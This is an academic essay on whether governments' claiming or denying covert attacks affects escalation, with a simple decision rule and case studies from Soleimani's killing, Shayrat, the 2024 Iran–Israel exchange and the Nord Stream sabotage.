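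Cormac and Aldrich accept Carson's point that silence can prevent escalation, but they find that governments also want some of their operations to be seen. In 1980 the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that Britain was sending arms to Afghanistan, partly because a denial would have given the Soviet Union less reason to seek a political settlement. Britain hinted at more than it was doing. Israel's 2007 strike on the Syrian reactor could deter other governments in the region, Iran above all, only if they did not believe Israel's denials. Such messages can also fail to get through. British special forces raids on Indonesian positions in the 1960s did not have the intended deterrent effect because communication within the Indonesian army was so poor.

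Implausible deniability can also win votes. Cormac and Aldrich note that Kennedy's approval rating rose to 82 per cent after the Bay of Pigs, but he had publicly accepted responsibility for the failure by then, so the rating is weak evidence that staying silent helps.

Cormac and Aldrich's other examples are a bigger problem for Carson's argument, because a state that stays silent is not always showing restraint. Russia's denials over Ukraine in 2014 created confusion about what was happening, which made it harder for other governments to respond before the damage was done. A victim that took the denials as a promise to stop at some point would have read too much into them. Cormac and Aldrich think such operations may lower the risk in a particular crisis but increase tension in the long run.

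Brown and Fazal's *#SorryNotSorry* explains why a government accused of a cyber operation might refuse to confirm or deny it. A denial would forfeit any reputation for being able to carry out such an attack, and an admission could worsen the crisis. By remaining a suspect, the government can keep some of that reputation with less danger.

Refusing to comment works only if the government does it consistently. If it denies the operations it did not carry out, observers will treat every "no comment" as a confession, so it has to refuse to comment even when it is innocent. Governments find this hard. Tony Blair told journalists in 2006 that his government never commented on intelligence matters, "except when we want to, obviously". Refusing to comment is also less useful after a missile strike than after a computer break-in, because few states could have fired the missile and radar may have tracked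 it.

Carson thinks an official admission still crosses a line, even when everyone can see through the secrecy. In his view, a government that refuses to admit what everyone can see keeps signalling that it wants the war to stay limited. In his reply to the roundtable, he says that wide press coverage reduces the benefit of secrecy for controlling escalation but does not eliminate it. In February 2018, for example, dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria. The deaths soon became public knowledge, but Cormac and Aldrich credit non-acknowledgement with helping to defuse the crisis.

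Reiter objects that the signal depends on conventions, such as calling soldiers volunteers, and that Carson does not explain why governments accept them. He also thinks the categories "covert" and "overt" are too crude. Besides the Chinese "volunteers" in Korea, he cites Germany, which made a real effort to hide its moderate-sized force in Spain, and the Americans who joined the Lincoln Battalion there without their government's approval. I think Reiter is right that the conventions need explaining, and Carson himself suggests experiments on how elites and the public react to open and covert action. But people can follow a convention without knowing why it exists, so this gap in the theory does not show that the line is imaginary.

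Reiter's point about military needs is harder to answer. By October 1950, China could not have driven American forces out of Korea with an army small enough to hide. Open operations are often bigger, and a rival may react to their size rather than their openness. Carson agrees that large ground wars are hard to conceal, but replies that a state can describe even a large army as volunteers.

Schuessler argues that the great powers could accept losing the wars in Carson's book, and doubts that they would show the same restraint in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where the stakes would be higher. Carson replies that leaders also fear unintended escalation, so they look for ways to control it even when neither side wants a bigger war. That explains why limits are hard to keep, but it does not address the case where one side would rather escalate than lose.

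Jessica Weeks, the third reviewer, doubts that elected leaders find silence so attractive, since voters who cannot see a response may think there isn't one. Carson's book includes only one large, free-standing covert intervention by a democracy, the American one in Afghanistan. Carson answers that leaders can combine covert action with a milder open response, or brief hawkish legislators privately.

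Weeks also notes that, in Carson's theory, governments are more likely to keep a rival's secret when others are keeping it too. This leaves open why the others do so, but we would expect it of tacit bargaining. It also means that one third party can end the silence by speaking out. Winter-Levy argues that satellite images, smartphones and private investigators such as the research group Bellingcat have made exposure more common. If so, governments will have fewer real secrets to keep, and the decision to acknowledge an attack will matter relatively more.

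### Which degree of acknowledgement stands out

Between saying nothing and making a full public claim, governments have several intermediate steps.

| Step | Example | How the government can still back away |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The Soviet Union on its pilots in Korea | It has nothing to retract |
| Hint | Reagan on aid to the Afghan resistance | Listeners misunderstood |
| Anonymous official | American drone strikes in Yemen | The official was wrong or had no authority |
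| State-linked media | Iranian state media on data centres in 2026 | The outlet made its own claim |
| Formal statement | Israel in 2018, on its 2007 strike in Syria | It can dispute only the details |
| Named target and stated reason | A letter to the UN Security Council reporting a strike in self-defence | It can hardly back away at all |

The checklist at the end of the previous section rules out most of these as a focal point. A hint fails the first test, that both sides can recognise a crossing, because some listeners will miss it. The victim may not know whether the leadership approved an anonymous briefing or a broadcast on state television. A formal statement in the government's own name leaves little doubt about that.

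The line also has to be all or nothing. Hints, leaks and broadcasts differ only by degree, and a victim that ignores a vague hint has no obvious reason to react to a slightly clearer one. Whether a government has said "we did this" is much closer to a yes-or-no question. A government can still blur the answer by admitting the strike but misdescribing the target, for example by calling a commercial data centre a military command post.

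A line holds better if ignoring a crossing would visibly concede something. A formal claim does best on this point because it prevents the victim from passing off inaction as ignorance, but its effect depends on timing. Israel admitted its strike on the Syrian reactor 11 years after the attack, when Syria conceded very little by not responding. The best candidate for a focal point is therefore a formal claim made promptly, while people still expect the victim to respond.

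Even a prompt claim satisfies the rest of the checklist less well. The attack may already have crossed a border or killed people, and those thresholds are at least as conspicuous as a claim. Governments have cared about deniability since the 1940s, but mostly for their own convenience, and it's not clear that rivals share an understanding that an open claim changes a conflict. For the threshold to hold, the victim of an unclaimed attack must also prefer tolerating it to fighting openly, which is plausible when the stakes are moderate but much less so in the kind of war that worries Schuessler.

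Another question on the checklist is whether there is another safe stopping place just beyond the line, and a very explicit claim can create an obvious one. A government that names its target and gives its reason makes the crossing unmistakable, but it can add in the same statement that the operation is over, or that it will attack only targets of that kind. If leaders expect the enemy to accept that stopping place, they have less to lose by claiming the attack, so they may be most willing to risk the most explicit kind of claim.

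## When a claimed attack leads to open retaliation

If a government claims an attack and announces in the same statement that the operation is over, the victim must then decide whether to retaliate openly, retaliate without admitting it, or do nothing.

The victim's intelligence service usually has a suspect by the time the cabinet meets, so a claim of responsibility may only confirm what the government already suspects. If the public also knows who carried out the attack, a failure to respond will look deliberate. The attacker may then feel free to strike again, and the government will look weak to people whose support it needs. But retaliation is also risky, because the attacker may strike back and the exchange may grow into a war.

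### A rule for the victim

A simple rule combines these considerations. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of its terms. The victim replies openly if

D + P > qW

Here D is the value of restoring deterrence, P is the harm from being seen to do nothing, q is the chance that a reply brings a wider war, and W is the harm from that war. One source of P is what political scientists call audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and not carrying it out.

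Suppose D = 2, q = 0.1 and W = 50, so a reply has an expected loss of 5. If nobody claims the attack, the government can say it is still investigating, and P is 1. Replying is worth 3, so the government stays silent. If the attacker claims the same attack, P rises to 4, replying is worth 6, and the government retaliates.

The result changes if the victim has more to gain from a reply or more to fear from a war.

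| Situation | Value of replying if unclaimed | Value of replying if claimed | Expected cost of replying | Effect of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 2, W = 50 | 3 | 6 | 5 | Turns silence into retaliation |
| D = 6, W = 50 | 7 | 10 | 5 | None, the victim retaliates anyway |
| D = 2, W = 100 | 3 | 6 | 10 | None, the victim stays silent anyway |

A claim therefore changes the victim's response only when qW − D falls between the two values of P, here 1 and 4. With D = 2 and W = 50, the chance that a reply brings a wider war has to be between 6 and 12 per cent. Below that range the victim retaliates even without a claim, and above it the victim does not retaliate even after one. Few governments can estimate such a risk to within six percentage points, so an attacker will often not know whether a claim would change the response.

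The rule is too simple because it assumes that a claim affects only P. A claim with a threat to punish any reply may raise q. A boastful claim may raise D, because other rivals are watching whether the victim tolerates it. The victim can also keep P low by denying that a claimed attack happened, as Pakistan did after India announced a raid in 2016.

Replies also differ in size. Suppose a small reply, with a warning beforehand, recovers half of D and three quarters of P and carries only a 4 per cent chance of war. After a claimed attack, it is worth 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 to the victim, while the full reply is worth 6 − 5 = 1. After an unclaimed attack, the small reply is worth 1 + 0.75 − 2 = −0.25, so silence is still better. On these numbers, a claim leads to open retaliation, but the retaliation is restrained and partly for show.

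### Soleimani, January 2020

On the night of 2–3 January 2020 an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad. He commanded the Quds Force, the foreign arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The US Department of Defense quickly claimed the killing. Its statement said the president had ordered it, accused Soleimani of planning attacks on American diplomats and troops, and said the aim was to deter future attacks. The historian Tim Naftali, quoted in Raw Story's *Pentagon claims credit for Qasem Soleimani assassination* (2020), thought this was the statement to issue "if you want Iran to respond violently to defend its prestige".

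Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, cited the American claim of responsibility as a grievance. The Iran Primer (2020), a website of the United States Institute of Peace, reproduces an interview of 7 January in which he listed three American mistakes. The first two were violating Iraq's sovereignty and hurting the feelings of people from India to Russia. The third was that the Americans had killed one of Iran's highest-ranking generals on foreign soil and "claimed responsibility for" it. He said Iran had a duty to protect its officials, so it would obviously respond. The foreign minister of an attacked country rarely names the claim among his grievances. But Zarif also cited the general's rank and Iran's duty to its officials, and either might have been enough to prompt retaliation without the claim.

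By then, Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, had asked his National Security Council for a direct and proportional attack that Iranian forces would carry out openly, according to Firstpost's *Supreme leader of Iran Ayatollah Ali Khamenei wants to put country's stamp*, a reprinted New York Times report. Iran had almost always used proxies since 1979. Hundreds of thousands of people had come out for the funeral, and Sanam Vakil of Chatham House, a research centre in London, said in the same report that hardliners on the council would see vigorous retaliation as the only rational response. She said doing nothing would look weak, invite further pressure and cause trouble at home and abroad. Both D and P in the rule were high.

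Early on 8 January, according to the International Crisis Group, Iran fired ballistic missiles, sixteen by the Pentagon's count, at two Iraqi bases that housed American troops. Al Arabiya's *Iran sent warning to Iraqi PM before attack on military base* (2020) reports that Iran had told Iraq's prime minister it would hit only places where American forces were, but not which ones. The Revolutionary Guards claimed the strike. According to The Iran Primer (2020), Zarif wrote that Iran "took and concluded proportionate measures in self-defense", and Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told an interviewer that what happened next depended on the United States. In remarks later that day, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *Iran Attack*, President Trump said that no Americans had been harmed and that Iran appeared to be standing down, and he announced new sanctions instead of a military response.

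This looks very much like the small reply with a warning, but the outcome also depended on luck. American officials rejected the idea that Iran had missed the troops on purpose, according to CBS News' *Iran says U.S. bears blame for Iranian forces shooting down plane*. One official said that American forces had several hours' warning, while soldiers at the main base remembered only minutes. Trump also spoke before doctors had found most of the injuries. The Pentagon later put the number of traumatic brain injuries at 109, according to Courthouse News' *109 US Troops Suffered Brain Injuries From Iran Strike*. Within hours of the missile strike, an Iranian air-defence operator mistook a passenger airliner for an incoming American missile and shot it down, killing everyone on board.

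The killing of the nuclear physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh near Tehran that November is one possible guide to whether Iran would have fired the missiles if Washington had said nothing. Nobody officially claimed it, and Iran blamed Israel but took no decisive action in return. The Stimson Center's *Assassination of Quds Force General Stirs Right-Wing Anger in Iran* describes seminary students in Qom holding placards that demanded "real severe revenge". The difference between Iran's two responses fits the idea that a claim matters. However, Fakhrizadeh was much less famous than Soleimani, and Iran had a good reason to wait because Trump had just lost an election.

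### Shayrat, April 2017

At 4:40 a.m. on 7 April 2017, Syrian time, the United States attacked Shayrat airbase with 59 cruise missiles from two destroyers. The Department of Defense's *Statement from Pentagon Spokesman Capt. Jeff Davis on U.S. strike in Syria* openly claimed the attack, named the base and the ships, and justified the strike as a proportional response to a chemical attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun three days earlier. According to CENTCOM (2017), the American military command for the region, Washington had notified Russia, whose forces also used the base, to prevent misinterpretation. Fox 5 DC's *US strike on Syria is widely hailed, but angers Russia* (2017), an Associated Press report, called the strike the first time the United States had directly targeted President Bashar al-Assad's forces.

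Syria did not retaliate militarily. Its information minister called the strike "limited in time and scope" and played down the chance of escalation, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Syria Strike Opens Doors for U.S. Strategy* (2017). Assad explained on 12 April that the missiles had come from hundreds of miles away, out of Syria's reach, and that "We're not a great power" (The Peninsula, *Transcript of exclusive AFP interview with Syria's Assad*, 2017). He said that six people had died at the base and that his forces could attack as well as before. His response would be to keep fighting the people he called terrorists, as he had for six years.

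After the United States struck a Syrian air base in April 2017, Assad's allies protested but did not retaliate militarily. Russia suspended the hotline that the American and Russian air forces used to avoid accidents, sent a frigate to the Mediterranean and promised to strengthen Syria's air defences. On 9 April, a joint command centre of Russia, Iran and allied militias said the United States had crossed "red lines" and threatened to meet any new aggression with force, according to Fortune's *Assad Allies Say U.S. Attack on Syria Air Base Crosses ‘Red Lines’* (2017), a Reuters report. The United States, Britain and France struck Syria in April 2018, after another chemical attack, and again met no military retaliation.

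Syria seems to belong in the bottom row of the table. It had little hope of deterring the United States, so D was small, and Assad could have lost everything in a war with the United States. His own explanation is only partly convincing, because the Reuters report also mentions hundreds of American special forces in northern Syria, who were within reach. A better explanation is that Assad was winning his civil war and did not want to give Washington a reason to join it fully. P may also have stayed low despite the claim, since six deaths were few in a war that had killed hundreds of thousands, and Assad's government controlled most of what Syrians in its territory could read about them.

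### Damascus, April 2024

On 1 April 2024, missiles destroyed a building in Iran's diplomatic compound in Damascus and killed seven Revolutionary Guards officers, including General Mohammad Reza Zahedi, who ran Iran's operations in Syria and Lebanon. Israel did not officially comment, but four Israeli officials told The New York Times that Israel was responsible, according to Semafor's *Airstrike in Damascus kills high-ranking Iranian commander, local media reports* (2024). Global Issues' *UN calls for restraint following Iran consulate attack in Syria* (2024) reports that a UN official told the Security Council the next day that Israel had "rarely claimed responsibility" for such attacks in Syria, though its officials had often acknowledged operating there.

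Israel's military spokesman, Daniel Hagari, came close to claiming the Damascus strike, justifying it without saying who had carried it out. TASS's *Israel says it struck Iran’s Revolutionary Guards site, not embassy in Damascus* quotes him telling CNN that "this is no consulate and this is no embassy". On 15 April he said that the dead had engaged in terrorism against Israel, a statement that L'Orient Today's *Israel army says those killed in Syria strike engaged in 'terrorism'* (2024) describes as the first official comment.

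Despite the ambiguity, Iran accused Israel on the day of the attack, in a *Letter dated 1 April 2024* from its Permanent Mission to the United Nations. The International Crisis Group (2024) records that on 10 April Khamenei said publicly that attacking the consulate was like attacking Iranian soil and that Israel would be punished, while Israel's foreign minister promised to strike Iran if Iran attacked from its own territory. After Khamenei's speech, Iran would have broken a public promise by doing nothing.

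Khamenei had already made several such promises. The Stimson Center's *How to prevent all-out war between Iran and Israel* reports that hardliners had criticised him for threatening "severe revenge" after earlier killings and not following through. Their anger grew after Israel killed another general, Razi Mousavi, on Christmas Day 2023, and one activist warned Khamenei that he would "face demise" if he did not respond swiftly. The political scientist Mohammad Mazhari wrote after the same killing that the regime could lose legitimacy even among its staunchest supporters if it stayed silent. If Iran had not responded to the Damascus strike either, Israel might have felt free to go on killing Iranian commanders. So D and P were both high although Israel had not claimed the strike, as in the second row of the table.

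Israel's silence may have made it harder for Iran to accept a diplomatic response. On 3 April the United States, Britain and France opposed a Security Council statement condemning the strike, and American diplomats argued that many of the facts were still unclear, according to Iran International's *UN Security Council Fails To Condemn Strike On Iran Embassy* (2024). In *The Position of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), Iran's Foreign Ministry cited the Council's failure to act as one reason Iran had "no choice" but to defend itself. But the ministry made this legal argument after the event, and the three governments might well have protected Israel even if it had claimed the strike.

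On the night of 13–14 April, Iran openly fired 170 drones, at least 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran’s Unprecedented Attack on Israel* (2024). Before the drones arrived, Iran's mission to the United Nations posted that "The matter can be deemed concluded", and Tehran sent Washington a similar message. Israel and its partners stopped about 99 per cent of the weapons, and four ballistic missiles did minor damage to an airbase. The commander of the Revolutionary Guards, Hossein Salami, said Iran had deliberately limited the operation, but the American ambassador told the Security Council that Iran had intended significant damage and death. The size of the barrage supports the ambassador's account, but Iran's announcement suggests it also wanted a way to end the exchange.

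### Isfahan, five days later

*Iran vows harsh response to IDF attacks but downplays Isfahan strike* (Lazaroff, 2024) reports that Israel, now the victim of a claimed attack, had said that such attacks could not become normal and that it would have to respond. President Biden urged Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to "take the win". On 19 April explosions sounded near the Iranian city of Isfahan. *Limited Strike by Israel, Muted Response from Iran* (The Iran Primer, 2024) reports that an American official told ABC News that Israeli aircraft had fired three missiles at a radar protecting the nuclear site at Natanz, and that satellite images later showed damage to a mobile radar at an airbase.

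Most Israeli officials obeyed a gag order, but the national security minister, Itamar Ben Gvir, who had wanted an overwhelming response, posted a single Hebrew word that translates as "weak". Israel had retaliated without claiming the attack, an option the rule leaves out. Iran's generals could still tell from an unclaimed reply what their air defences had failed to stop, so the reply recovered some of D. It also kept q low, because Iran could overlook it.

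Iran took the chance to play down the attack. The foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, told NBC News that "What happened last night was not a strike" and compared the drones to children's toys. He said they had taken off inside Iran and flown a few hundred metres, and that there was no proof of a connection to Israel (The Week, *Iran downplays Isfahan drone attack, says Israel link not established yet*, 2024). Other officials blamed "infiltrators", and a senior official told Reuters that Iran did not plan to retaliate. The direct exchange stopped until Iran fired missiles at Israel again that October.

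Five days earlier, Salami had promised that Iran would answer every Israeli attack from then on. By refusing to call the explosions an Israeli attack, Iran could let this one pass without openly breaking his promise. Lazaroff quotes Amir-Abdollahian as saying that Iran's response would be immediate and "to the maximum" if Israel took decisive action "and this is proven to us". An official Israeli claim would have supplied that proof.

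Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group concluded that Israel had stayed within "the grey zone of covert operations" and so allowed Iran to absorb the attack without retaliating. This is close to Carson's account of enemies who keep silent together, although this attack was widely reported. Vaez also cited the strike's limited size, and it is hard to separate the effect of size from that of Israel's silence. Iran might have let even a claimed strike on one radar pass without retaliating, as Syria had done after a much larger one. Iran would have found it much harder to dismiss an unclaimed strike that killed fifty people in Isfahan as the work of infiltrators with toys.

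### What four chosen cases can show

The four cases show that a victim may leave even a very explicit claim unanswered, as after Shayrat, and may retaliate openly without a claim, as after Damascus. Israel claimed neither the Damascus strike nor the Isfahan strike less than three weeks later, yet Iran answered the first with more than 300 drones and missiles and the second with jokes about toys. Something other than acknowledgement must explain the difference. The obvious possible reasons are that the Damascus strike killed seven officers and hit a diplomatic compound.

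The four cases were chosen to include one for each combination of claim and reply, so they cannot show a correlation between the two or how often a claim is decisive. Estimating that would require a full list of attacks, including those that victims concealed. It would also have to account for selection effects, since governments may claim mainly the attacks they expect to get away with. Iran was the victim in three of the cases and an ally of the victim in the fourth, so the lessons may apply mostly to Khamenei's government.

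The rule is also too easy to fit to the facts afterwards. Anyone who knows that Syria stayed quiet can decide that W must have been large. A fairer test would have analysts write down their estimates of D, P, q and W before the victim acts. Some did publish forecasts in January 2020. *Soleimani's killing* (Vatanka, 2020), written the day after the strike, said that Iran would be under considerable pressure to retaliate, if only to save face, but that war need not follow, which was right. In the New York Times report four days after the strike, Afshon Ostovar, an Iran scholar at the Naval Postgraduate School, said that nobody knew how Iran would respond and that he doubted Iran knew either.

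Isfahan is the best candidate for the middle band. Salami had publicly committed Iran to answering the next attack, the damage was small enough to overlook, and Iran's foreign minister made retaliation depend on proof. If Israel had announced the strike that morning, Iran would have had to either break Salami's promise, which it might still have done, or fire again at a country that had just shown it could reach the defences around Natanz.

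## Whether damage and weapons matter more than the claim

Iran may have chosen not to retaliate for the Isfahan strike because Israel never claimed it, or because damage to one radar was not worth a war. These two explanations are hard to separate for many other attacks too, because unclaimed attacks tend to be small.

At least four things besides the claim could decide how a victim reacts. A government may respond more strongly to a missile than to a computer break-in that does the same harm. It may care about the harm, above all whether anyone died. It may care where the attack happened, because an attack on its own soil is harder to overlook than one at sea or in a third country. Or it may look mainly at the stakes and fight for whatever it considers vital, regardless of how it was attacked.

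According to Farrell and Glaser (2018), American doctrine for cyber war already takes account of harm. On this logic, an attack's effects should decide the response, not the weapon used. They refine this approach. For example, planners may expect a computer attack and a bomb to do equal damage but be much less sure about the computer attack. Enemies may also recognise salient thresholds that have little to do with damage.

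### Equal harm from different weapons

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider describe, on the political science website Good Authority, a survey experiment that separates the effect of the weapon from the effect of the harm. They recruited almost 1,100 American citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each person read about an attack on critical American infrastructure and said what retaliation they would support. Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, lists nine scenarios, all attacks on an American power plant. The attack is cyber, conventional or nuclear, and causes economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. Some combinations are strange, such as a nuclear attack with only economic effects, but they allow a comparison of weapons while the harm stays the same.

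Kreps and Schneider's 2019 article *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* reports how survey respondents reacted to attacks that killed thousands of Americans. Forty-two per cent supported airstrikes after a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent after a conventional attack and 62 per cent after a nuclear one. If only the harm mattered, the three figures would be about equal. Kreps and Schneider therefore call the gap between cyber and other attacks a firebreak. People seem to treat cyberattacks differently even when the damage is the same.

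The survey is better evidence that there is a gap between cyber and conventional attacks than of how big it is. If the respondents were divided evenly among nine scenarios, about 120 people read each one, and the 13-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The 7-point gap between conventional and nuclear attacks could easily be chance. "Firebreak" is also a strong word for this result. Strategists expect a firebreak to stop escalation, but public opinion is hardly a reliable barrier when 42 per cent support bombing another country.

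Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons for the gap. Americans had never seen a cyberattack kill large numbers of people, so they may not have been able to imagine how they would feel. Deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days later, and hackers use no bombs or bullets to frighten people. Kreps and Schneider also say that identifying a hacker will never be as easy as identifying who launched an airstrike. This complicates the result, because respondents may have gone easier on the cyberattack partly out of doubt about who did it. The nine scenarios vary the weapon and the harm but not the claim, so they can't show how respondents would react if a foreign president went on television and took responsibility for the hack.

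Harm mattered more in other surveys. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed 2,028 people television news reports of cyber and conventional terror attacks, and found that among the cyberattacks, only the lethal ones produced strong support for military strikes. Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that Americans' preferred response to a cyberattack depends heavily on the harm and on who launched it, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). The weapon could still have a smaller effect, since a lethal cyberattack may provoke people much more than a nonlethal one but less than a bomb.

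The respondents did not face the consequences of their answers, and they had no intelligence briefings, military advice about the enemy's likely reply or contact with allies. In the rule for the victim set out earlier, a survey measures part of P, the harm a government suffers from being seen to do nothing, but reveals very little about the government's fear of a wider war. Leaders may well be more cautious than voters. Kreps and Schneider cite crisis wargames in which American decision-makers were more likely to ignore cyberattacks of any level than to answer them with military force. A sample of Americans also cannot show how much public anger matters to a government that controls its own press.

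### Why hacking rarely leads to war

Governments hack each other constantly and have almost never gone to war over it. A paper from the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, examines cyber actions from 2000 to 2016 and finds few aggressive attacks meant to have a dramatic, decisive effect. Attacks in that period neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued in 2019 that cyber escalation has not occurred because cyber operations are poor tools for it, according to a summary of their article by SIWPS, a research institute at Columbia University. They describe four limits. A government that wants to retaliate may lack access to a suitable network when it needs it. Even with access, the effects are uncertain and often small. Using the access may also mean losing it and the intelligence it provides. And because the original attack usually did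 limited harm, the victim seldom sees a reason to respond with bombs.

The two researchers developed this into a book in 2023, after Borghard had changed her name to Erica Lonergan. Lonergan and Lonergan's *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* adds that secrecy and plausible deniability can give leaders time for tempers to cool. It also makes an exception for a narrow set of conditions, chiefly cyber threats to nuclear command systems, which could cause unintended escalation.

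The same research offers two explanations for why hacking stays limited. One is that it does little damage, in which case a data centre that burned down after a hack would provoke a strong response even if nobody claimed responsibility. The other is that it stays secret, in which case an official claim could be dangerous even after a minor attack. It is hard to separate these explanations using past cases, because very few cyberattacks have been either destructive or officially claimed.

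The record also comes mostly from calm periods. Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that the effect of cyber operations on stability depends on the political situation. Since the end of the Cold War, these operations have worked as a pressure-release valve by giving leaders a nonlethal option. But relations between states can change quickly, and Healey and Jervis also describe a mechanism called "Spark". Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* is more sceptical, and finds no basis in experience or research for confidence about a crisis between nuclear-armed equals.

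Wargames can at least put players into such a crisis. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran one with 580 players and found that fear of weaknesses in their own nuclear networks did not push players to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence that they could hack the enemy's networks was more dangerous, because it encouraged attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

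In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the American political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames to isolate the effect of having a crew on board an aircraft that is lost. Teams of security professionals responded to the loss of either a crewed aircraft or a drone, and those that lost a drone used less force. Both losses involved a physical attack on a military aircraft, so the difference comes from the loss of the crew rather than the type of attack.

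A real case from June 2019 closely resembles the game. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million and immediately said so. President Trump prepared airstrikes but called them off, saying they would have killed about 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States did not answer with open force even though the attack was physical, expensive and openly claimed. This counts against the view that a claim is usually decisive, though Trump may have had other reasons for holding back, including his often repeated wish to stay out of wars in the Middle East.

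### Why silent attacks look safer than they are

Unclaimed attacks tend to differ from claimed ones in several ways. A passage in War on the Rocks describes cyber operations as secret, hard to attribute and generally less destructive than most conventional attacks. If such operations rarely escalate, any of these three traits could be the reason.

Suppose a researcher collects data on 100 attacks, and that claims have no effect on retaliation. Suppose also that victims retaliate openly after 60 per cent of the attacks that kill someone and 10 per cent of those that don't, and that governments mostly claim the deadly ones.

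| | Deadly attacks | Other attacks | Open retaliation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed | 40 | 10 | 24 + 1 = 25 | 50% |
| Unclaimed | 10 | 40 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 20% |

In this example, claimed attacks lead to retaliation two and a half times as often as unclaimed ones, even though the claim had no effect. Statisticians call this confounding. The researcher could remove it here by comparing deadly attacks only with other deadly attacks. With real cases, the researcher would also have to match the weapon, the place, the stakes and the history between the two states, and too few attacks are known for that.

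Intentions are harder to correct for than deaths. A government that already wants to avoid a war is more likely to keep quiet, but also to choose its target carefully, warn bystanders and stop after one attack. The calm that follows may come from that restraint rather than from silence. Other biases can make silence look less effective than it is. Governments may mainly claim attacks on victims too weak to hit back, which would make claims look safer than they are, and the list of known attacks leaves out some of the cases in which silence worked best.

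Secrecy may also limit the size of an attack. Shulsky pointed out that a government that wants to deny a covert intervention has to limit the force it uses. If so, a researcher who compares only attacks of equal size will miss a benefit of secrecy. But that benefit would come from the smaller attack, so it isn't evidence that the claim itself is a threshold.

An experiment can avoid these problems by describing the same attack to everyone and changing only what the attacker says about it. The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* documents three experiments on why nominally covert actions avoid escalation, the first with 954 respondents. The article reports that people in the target country demanded less escalation when the attacker denied responsibility, even though public evidence contradicted the denial. This is the most direct support for the idea that acknowledgement matters, but the denial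 worked partly by making some respondents less sure who the attacker was. The effect might therefore be smaller where nobody doubts who was responsible.

Sukin and Hedgecock reach a different conclusion, that deniable attacks make retaliation more likely but milder. They also insist on separating denial from uncertainty. Their finding may be compatible with the earlier one, since the public could want a weaker response and still want some response. But if Sukin and Hedgecock are right, an attacker that stays silent should still expect mild retaliation.

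### Nord Stream

The sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany is a useful test because the attackers used explosives and nobody claimed responsibility. In BGH's *StB 60/25* (2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered it highly probable that seven people sailed from the German island of Rügen in a rented yacht, the *Andromeda*, and that divers fixed four charges with timers to the pipes at a depth of 70 to 80 metres. Each charge contained at least 14 kilograms of military explosive. The charges destroyed three of the four lines on 26 September 2022, and nobody had repaired them by the time of the decision.

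Nord Stream 1 once carried about half the gas Germany used in a year. Russia had already stopped deliveries in August 2022, according to Associated Press' *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026), so Germany lost the option of buying that gas again rather than a supply it was using. The explosions killed nobody.

No government responded to the 2022 Nord Stream pipeline explosions with open force. Russia accused American and British intelligence agencies of involvement but did not attack either country. This counts against the idea that using explosives is enough to provoke open retaliation. The reason for the restraint is less clear. The attack was unclaimed, nobody had died, the charges went off outside any country's territory, and the culprit was still uncertain, and any of these could help explain it.

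In another attack that autumn, on 8 October, a truck bomb damaged the bridge between Russia and occupied Crimea and killed several people. Ukraine did not officially claim the attack at the time, but two days later Russia fired dozens of missiles at Ukrainian cities, and Putin presented them as an answer to the bombing. Russia may have planned the barrage earlier, and it was already at war with Ukraine. Even so, the deaths and the bridge's importance to Russia seem to have mattered more than the lack of a claim.

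Investigators have since removed much of the doubt about Nord Stream. Italian police arrested Serhii K., a former Ukrainian army officer, in August 2025, and Italy handed him over to Germany that November. In December, the Federal Court of Justice found it highly probable that a foreign state had ordered the sabotage. *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors* (Ford, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged Serhii K. on 1 July 2026 and said the next day that he had acted on the orders of Ukrainian state authorities. President Zelenskyy has denied that Ukraine was involved.

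The trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October. The defence says that Serhii K. was in Ukraine during the attack and had nothing to do with it, according to Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia’s invasion* (2026). German prosecutors have issued seven arrest warrants, but only one other suspect is in custody. A Polish court refused to extradite that suspect in 2025. Croatian police arrested him in August 2026, and unconfirmed reports say he had gone there for the filming of a movie about the bombing. On 27 October the Hamburg court refused to end the case, according to Kahlcke's *Nord-Stream-Verfahren geht weiter* (2026). The defence had argued, among other things, that its client lacked official permission to testify. Ukraine would find it awkward to release an officer from secrecy about an operation it says it did not carry out. By early December the court had held almost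 a third of its planned hearings, which run until June 2027, and had set no date for a verdict, according to *Следствие подвели* (Бойков and Костина, 2026) in the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

Uncertainty was probably not the only thing restraining Germany, since its behaviour did not change as its own prosecutors grew surer. The government has declined to comment on the trial, pointing out that there is no verdict and that the courts are independent. *Nord Stream on Trial* (Teige, 2026) reports that in a written reply of 13 November, the government also cited the confidentiality of criminal cases when it refused to give parliament details about a request for legal assistance involving Ukraine. The acknowledgement theory would predict this behaviour, because Ukraine admits nothing and Germany can therefore treat the sabotage as a crime by individuals and leave it to judges. But the stakes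 explain it at least as well, since Germany is Ukraine's biggest supporter and does not want Russia to win the war.

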